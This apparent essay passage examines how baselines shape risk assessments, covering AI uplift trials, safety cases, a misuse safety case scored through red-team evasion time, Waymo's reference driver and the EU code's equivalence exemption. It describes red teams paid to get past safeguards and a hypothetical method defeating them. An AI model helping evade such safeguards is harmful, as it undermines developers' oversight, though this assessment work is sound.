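The results for individual tasks were slightly more worrying. The AI group succeeded more often on four of the five, and Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so anything from a modest hindrance to a large benefit is plausible.

The trial is good evidence that, as of mid-2025, models with strong scores on written biology tests did not give novices a large advantage in the laboratory. It is much weaker evidence about the far more capable models of late 2026, or about users with more AI practice. Trained biologists could benefit more than novices, because they can carry out advice that a beginner would get wrong, or less, because they already know most of what a model would tell them.

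The trial also did not measure marginal risk relative to rival models. That would require three groups: one with the internet alone, one with the best existing models and one with the new model. The internet-only group would serve the same purpose as an untreated group in a drug trial.

### Fixed baselines and joint reports

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) contrasts marginal risk assessments with static historical standards set at a particular point in time, such as OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools. Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons. Fixing the year prevents the baseline from drifting, so the fifth release in the table above would show an increase of 61% instead of 10%.

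The measured increase in risk still depends on the baseline year. If 5% of novices would succeed at some dangerous task with the tools of 2021, 8% with the models of 2023 and 10% with a new model, the new model doubles the success rate relative to 2021 but raises it by only a quarter relative to 2023.

An old baseline also becomes harder to recreate. Researchers can stop a control group from using AI models, as Hong and colleagues did, but they can't remove what participants have learned from chatbots or what AI has added to the web. Once every leading model clearly exceeds the 2021 baseline, the comparison no longer helps a company decide which new model needs the most attention. A fixed baseline is therefore better for deciding whether safeguards are necessary than for deciding which ones to improve next.

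It also does little good if the company can relax the consequences, as OpenAI's competitor clause allows.

A better approach is to report several figures together. In the example at the start of this section, a company could publish the 1% risk without modern AI, the 3% with existing models and the 3.2% with its own model added. Readers could then see that the company adds little and that the total has more than tripled. The 2025 review recommends that developers state which baseline they use, share more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the total before it becomes unacceptable. Anthropic has moved towards this approach by promising to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small.

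But a single company can't reliably estimate the total, because it doesn't know enough about its rivals' safeguards. A regulator or another body with access to every developer could estimate the harm with all their safeguards and with none. In the two-developer example, it would report harm of 0 with the safeguards and 100 without them, a difference that neither company's own analysis would show. The real figures would be very uncertain, particularly for biological attacks, but even a rough joint estimate would be more useful to a government than a precise report from each company that its own safeguard has no effect.

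Publishing the estimate wouldn't change the incentives of a developer that bears only 5 of the 100 units of harm. For that developer, the regulator would also need the power to require safeguards.

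## Safety cases that argue from a reference

A regulator with that power could also require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety policies. Many safety cases rely on a comparison with another system or with human performance. Engineers usually call this baseline the reference.

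### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a company wants to replace its programmers' approval prompts with a classifier. Its safety case would have five parts, and the baseline affects all of them.

| Part | Example | Role of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The coding agent is acceptably safe with the classifier | "Acceptably safe" might mean no worse than manual approval |
| Context | 200 programmers working on internal tools | Determines whose approvals to compare with |
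| Argument | The classifier misses fewer dangerous commands than the programmers do, so switching reduces harm | Supplies the comparison |
| Evidence | Catch rates for both on the same commands | Needs measuring as carefully as the classifier |
| Assumptions | The programmers review commands at work as they did in the test | Must not have changed since the test |

It is easy to leave the argument out of a safety case. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for linking evidence directly to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without explaining why that evidence is enough. For the company, a catch rate of 85% supports switching only if the company also shows that the programmers catch a smaller share.

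Feakins and colleagues also object that safety cases for advanced AI concentrate on tests shortly before release. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. The criticism also applies to comparisons, because a favourable comparison at release can't show whether a much safer design was available a year earlier.

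*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two forms of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't do anything dangerous enough to matter. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model has dangerous capabilities but relies on safeguards. A control case needs an estimate of what would happen without the safeguards or without the model, and these two baselines can lead to very different conclusions.

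### Three kinds of top claim

A safety case's top-level claim may be that risk is below a fixed limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives the example of US aviation, where failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Such a claim needs no reference, but it needs an estimate of absolute risk, which testing alone can rarely provide. By the 3/n rule for zero failures, an aircraft maker would need three billion flight hours without such a failure to be 95% confident of meeting the limit. Engineers instead estimate the risk from the known reliability of the aircraft's parts, but nobody understands the parts of a large AI model well enough to do the same.

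British safety regulation also relies on a second kind of claim, that risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A company must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. If a measure costs C and prevents expected harm worth B, the company must adopt it when

C ≤ k × B

where k is how many times larger than the benefit a cost must be to count as grossly disproportionate. Suppose that the company's safeguards leave $20,000 of expected harm a year, and that a second check would cost $15,000 and prevent half of it. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the check. With k at 3, the company has to add it, because $15,000 is less than $30,000.

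The reference in an ALARP claim is the company's own system without the next measure. A system can therefore satisfy the claim and still be more dangerous than the one it replaces, if making it any safer would be extremely expensive. Regulators can prevent this by combining ALARP with a fixed limit on risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that in the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

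The third kind of claim is that a system is at least as safe as a reference. The EU's common safety method for railways, Regulation 402/2013, has detailed rules for this. A company can argue that a new system is acceptable because it resembles one already in service. The reference must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval today. It must also have similar functions and run in similar conditions. Where the new system differs, the company has to show that it is at least as safe.

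The requirement that the reference could still win approval is particularly valuable because it stops a company from choosing an outdated signalling system just because it is still in place. By contrast, a US medical device can still have a predicate from before 1976.

European transport regulation also uses a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". "Globally" means the comparison covers the system as a whole. For example, an old train might have 3 derailments and 1 door accident over some period, while a new one has 1 derailment and 2 door accidents. If the accidents are equally serious, the new train passes. This gives engineers useful freedom to trade one risk against another, but passengers near the doors are worse off.

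A system that is safer than its reference can still exceed a fixed risk limit, and whether its risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) depends on what the next improvement would cost.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a control case for a hypothetical AI assistant. Without safeguards, the assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer first measures how much time the safeguards cost an attacker:

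1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask.
2. A red team, whose members earn money by getting past the safeguards, tries to obtain useful answers. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant without safeguards).
3. The developer adds time for banned accounts. Red-team members keep their accounts during the main test, and a separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban.
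4. The developer combines the results into a curve that relates time spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

An "uplift model" then converts lost time into risk. Suppose that an attacker without safeguards to evade makes Q requests a day, so that r requests take r/Q days. Safeguards add E(r) days. If p_pre(t) is the chance of success after t days with the unguarded assistant, and p_post(t) is the chance with the guarded one, then

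p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

In other words, the attacker makes the same progress but more slowly, and may run out of time or patience. If every attacker spends the same amount of time, the risk that the guarded assistant adds to a world with no assistant is

U = a × D × (p_post − p_none)

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, and p_none is the chance of success with no assistant. The full model averages over attackers who spend different amounts of time. (The printed equation for risk without an assistant contains p_pre, but the definitions around it make clear that this should be p_none.)

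Clymer and colleagues leave the dangerous activity unspecified, so the values below are invented.

| Input | Source | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | Expert judgement | 10 |
| Damage per success | Expert judgement | $1 billion |
| Time an attacker spends | Expert judgement | 100 days |
| Chance of success with no assistant | Expert judgement | 1% after 100 days |
| Chance of success with an unguarded assistant | Expert judgement, informed by capability tests | 2% after 50 days, 5% after 100 |
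| Requests a day | Expert judgement, informed by capability tests | 1 |
| Time lost to safeguards | Red-team test | 1 extra day per request |

Only the last of the seven inputs comes from testing the safeguards. In this example, the safeguards double the time each request takes, so an attacker completes 50 requests in 100 days instead of 100 requests. An attacker who uses the guarded assistant for 100 days therefore has the same 2% chance of success as one who uses an unguarded assistant for 50 days.

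### The same safeguards against two references

| World | Chance of success | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1% | $100 million |
| Unguarded assistant | 5% | $500 million |
| Guarded assistant | 2% | $200 million |

The safeguards cut expected damage by 60% compared with releasing the assistant unguarded, but releasing the guarded assistant still doubles expected damage compared with having no assistant. The first comparison is useful for choosing between safeguards, but a developer deciding whether to release the assistant at all needs the second.

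Clymer and colleagues use a case without an assistant as the reference for their final estimate. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that AI safety research should measure how much a model increases a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow.

The wording of the top claim matters even after the reference is settled. Clymer and colleagues say in one place that the assistant does not pose risk above a threshold, and in another that it does not increase risk above a threshold. If the threshold were $150 million a year, the guarded assistant would pass a test of added risk, at $100 million, but fail a test of total risk, at $200 million.

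The estimate of added risk also depends heavily on p_none, an expert's guess at an attacker's chance of success without the assistant. If the true chance were 0.5% instead of 1%, the assistant would add $150 million of expected damage instead of $100 million. A cautious expert should therefore guess low for p_none, even though the cautious guess for most other inputs is high, because overestimating p_none makes the added risk look smaller than it is.

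Experiments could replace some of the guesses, though rarely with much precision. The trial with 153 biology novices had a control group with internet access but no AI models, which is the right kind of reference. But a trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% success rate from a 2% one.

The model can also understate risk when safeguards are very strong, because it assumes that attackers keep struggling with them, when they could give up on the assistant and use a search engine. Suppose that each request took nine extra days, so that an attacker completed only 10 in 100 days, and that the chance of success after 10 days with an unguarded assistant were 0.2%. The model would then put the chance with the guarded assistant at 0.2%, well below the 1% with no assistant, so releasing the assistant would seem to prevent attacks. A developer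 should use whichever is larger, p_post or p_none, so that it doesn't take credit for wasting attackers' time.

The model also assumes that releasing the assistant doesn't change the number of attempts. If its release encouraged 5 more people to try each year, expected damage with the guarded assistant would be $300 million, and the added risk would double to $200 million.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), whose researchers helped write the safety case, considers the case's key contribution to be the link between red-team results and risk estimates. This link improves on reporting only that a red team needed 40 hours to get past a filter, because nobody can interpret that figure without knowing what attackers would do with the hours. But Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They also say that this kind of case is hard to make for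 harms that need only a few requests or happen quickly.

Their safety case does include a plan for when the safeguards fail. The developer keeps testing after release and has a month to respond if the estimated risk is heading above the threshold. In one simulation, someone discovers a method that defeats all the safeguards at once, but risk takes three months to exceed the threshold because novices need time to carry out an attack. The developer would therefore have time to respond in that simulation, but its parameters were only examples. Feakins and colleagues would probably still want more about decisions during training, such as whether the developer could have removed the dangerous knowledge from the model.

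### A driver who is always attentive

The human reference for an automated car could be an ordinary driver, who is sometimes tired, drunk or looking at a phone, or one who is always rested, sober and attentive. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, built a model of the second kind called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), which represents a sober driver who is already looking at the danger when it appears. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo puts its software and the model through the same scenarios, in which another road user creates the danger, and compares how many collisions each has and how many of those would cause injury.

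NIEON is an expert baseline and not an ideal one, since even an attentive driver needs time to react. The strictness of the test depends on how much time the model gets. If a car travels at speed v, its driver responds after t seconds and it then brakes at a constant rate b, it stops after a distance of

v × t + v² / (2b)

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) when an obstacle appears 30 metres ahead, and that it can brake at 8 metres per second squared.

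| Driver | Response time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fast attentive driver | 0.9 seconds | Stops 2.4 metres short |
| Invented automated car | 1.1 seconds | Hits at 11 km/h |
| Slower attentive driver | 1.2 seconds | Hits at 21 km/h |
| Distracted driver | 2.5 seconds | Hits at 54 km/h |

The automated car does worse than the fast attentive driver but better than the slower attentive one, so a difference of 0.3 seconds in the reference changes the result. Waymo based NIEON's response times on data from human drivers who were watching the road, which limits how unrealistic the model can be. But Waymo still chooses how strict its own test is, because it can make the model faster or slower, which is roughly like choosing a different percentile of those drivers.

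The comparison also depends on what the reference driver can do. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) compares NIEON with other reference drivers, including a Japanese one that appears in United Nations rules and is meant to represent a competent driver. NIEON and the Japanese driver brake similarly, but NIEON can also steer around an obstacle. If a collision can be avoided only by steering, a reference driver limited to braking will crash, and an automated car that also crashes will look no worse.

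Comparing actual crash rates with those of ordinary drivers is a different test. Suppose ordinary drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, and would have 40 if they were all sober and attentive. An automated fleet with 50 crashes over the same distance would have half as many as ordinary drivers but 25% more than sober, attentive ones. A city whose residents would otherwise drive themselves should care mostly about the first comparison. If the fleet were replacing professional bus drivers with excellent records, the second would be closer to how the replaced drivers actually perform.

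Real crash data also include crashes that the automated car causes, which tests of its response to other people's mistakes leave out. But fatal crashes are so rare that it takes a long time to measure their rate. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. Simulated comparisons with a model driver are available much sooner, so it makes sense to use both.

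Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines the two baselines. Its safety principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to be safer than they would be without them. If the invented fleet with 50 crashes replaced ordinary drivers, it would probably meet the second aim but fail the first. The Act's phrase excludes drunk and distracted drivers but doesn't specify a response time, so someone still has to define "careful and competent" in numbers, as Waymo did for its attentive driver.

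### "Similarly safe or safer" AI models

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI lets developers make an equivalence argument about a whole model. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions relative to a "safe reference model":

1. The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
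2. The new model scores no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference, such as in architecture or safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

The developer must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty. In return, it doesn't need independent outside evaluators to test the new model for that risk. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the web version of the same text, also exempts it from giving outside evaluators free access after release. If the new model is similarly safe for every risk the developer has identified, the developer doesn't have to send regulators the updates otherwise required every six months.

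If the reference model came out after the code's publication in July 2025, its developer must have completed the full risk assessment, found the risk acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office. A model already on the market by then doesn't need that assessment. In both cases, the developer must know enough about the model and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

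Claude Opus 4 therefore meets the age condition, even though Anthropic gave it stronger protections without determining whether it needed them. It could still be a good reference, since those protections may work well. But the railway rule is stricter, because it requires a reference system to be good enough for approval today, whatever its age.

The condition on benchmark scores is the best part of the provision, because an AI model that is clearly more capable than its reference normally loses the exemption. US medical device rules, by contrast, allow a device to be more powerful than its predicate. New flagship models usually outperform their predecessors, so they need a full assessment. The provision mostly helps smaller or cheaper models, for which repeating every test would often be wasteful.

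The condition works only if the benchmarks can reveal a difference. If both models score 98% on an easy biology test, the new one could be far more capable and still appear equivalent. The code requires the benchmarks to be at least state of the art, which reduces this problem. The third condition is weaker because it covers only known differences, and a developer that tests less will know of fewer. A new model with lower scores could also be easier to trick into giving dangerous answers, which a capability benchmark wouldn't detect.

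The rules for similarly safe models set no explicit limit on chains, in which model C relies on model B, and B relied on model A. A newer reference model must have completed the full assessment, so B might not qualify if it skipped the outside evaluation. But the code exempts B from that evaluation, so a developer could argue that B has completed everything required of it. If that reading is right, the small increases allowed at each step could add up. The AI Office could close this gap by requiring every reference model to have had its own outside evaluation.

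A chain could also delay the response to bad news. If A loses its status as a safe reference, the developer has six months to find another reference for B or complete the skipped parts of B's assessment. If B then fails, the developer could claim another six months for C. On a stricter reading, doubts about A are already reasonable grounds to doubt B, so both periods would start together.

The developer has to justify its use of the exemption in its report to the AI Office, so someone outside the company can check the reasoning. The Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models, which let it insist on answers, took effect only on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

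### Comparing two systems without an answer key

These comparisons only work if someone can recognise a collision or a dangerous answer. MARIA, a framework by Chen and colleagues (2025), is meant for decisions where nobody knows the right answer. It compares the new system directly with the old one.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* uses the same approach in its tender evaluation example. The measures include consistency, agreement between evaluators, fairness to bidders and efficiency, and results are also checked against thresholds in a secondary argument. The safety case's conclusion is that the human–AI pair is no worse than two humans, partly because of the 0.2% difference in inconsistency.

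With 200 cases, 0.2% is less than half a case. If each pair had judged a separate set of 200 and about 5% of decisions had been inconsistent, the 95% confidence interval would extend roughly 4 percentage points on either side of the difference. A claim of "no worse" would then need a margin of more than 4 points. Judging the same cases would probably give a more precise result, but the claim would still need a margin.

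When each decision is either right or wrong, disagreements between the two systems provide much stronger evidence. Wherever the systems agree, both are right or both are wrong, so those cases can't make one more accurate than the other. If e_new and e_old are the two error rates and x is the share of cases on which the systems disagree, then

|e_new − e_old| ≤ x

If a new system disagrees with the old one on 3% of 10,000 cases, it can be at most 3 percentage points less accurate on those cases, even if nobody knows any of the correct answers. A company that allowed a 5-point margin could show that the new system is within it on those cases without checking which answers are correct.

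Experts could also examine only the 300 disagreements. If they found the new system right in 180 and the old one right in 120, the company would know that the new system made 60 fewer errors, without checking the other 9,700 cases. It still wouldn't know the residual risk, because both systems could have made the same mistake in thousands of those 9,700.

### One claim in full

A company that replaces approval prompts with a classifier might say only that "the safeguard reduces risk". Nobody could test that sentence, because almost any result would be consistent with it for some reference. With invented figures, a full version could read:

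> For our 200 programmers working on internal tools, replacing today's approval prompts with version 3 of the classifier at least halves the number of dangerous shell commands that run. In a June test on copies of our own code, the programmers blocked 400 of 1,000 dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 850. The claim covers up to 40% more commands than we run now, but not production servers. We will withdraw it and test again if volume grows by more than 40%, if the classifier blocks fewer than 80% of dangerous commands in a monthly test, or if we change the model behind the coding agent.

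The test results suggest a 75% reduction at the current volume, so the company's claim of a 50% reduction leaves a large margin. Suppose both numerical limits were reached at once, with 40% more commands, the same share of them dangerous, and a classifier that caught only 80% of the dangerous ones. For every 100 dangerous commands today, there would be 140, and 28 would get through. The programmers' true catch rate might be as high as 43%, the top of its 95% confidence interval, in which case they would miss 57 of today's 100. The reduction would still be 51%.

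Naming the events that would reopen the claim is the hardest part for a company to do voluntarily, because critics can then check whether those events have happened. The European Commission's text has a similar requirement for developers of the most capable models, whose reports must include the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold.

The company should probably add a condition about the reference, because its claim is only about today's prompts. The best display in the study by Hossain and colleagues raised people's catch rate to 76%. If the company's programmers did as well with a similar display, they would miss 24 dangerous commands in 100. The classifier, which misses 15, would then reduce the number of missed commands by 38%, and the company could no longer say that the classifier halves it.
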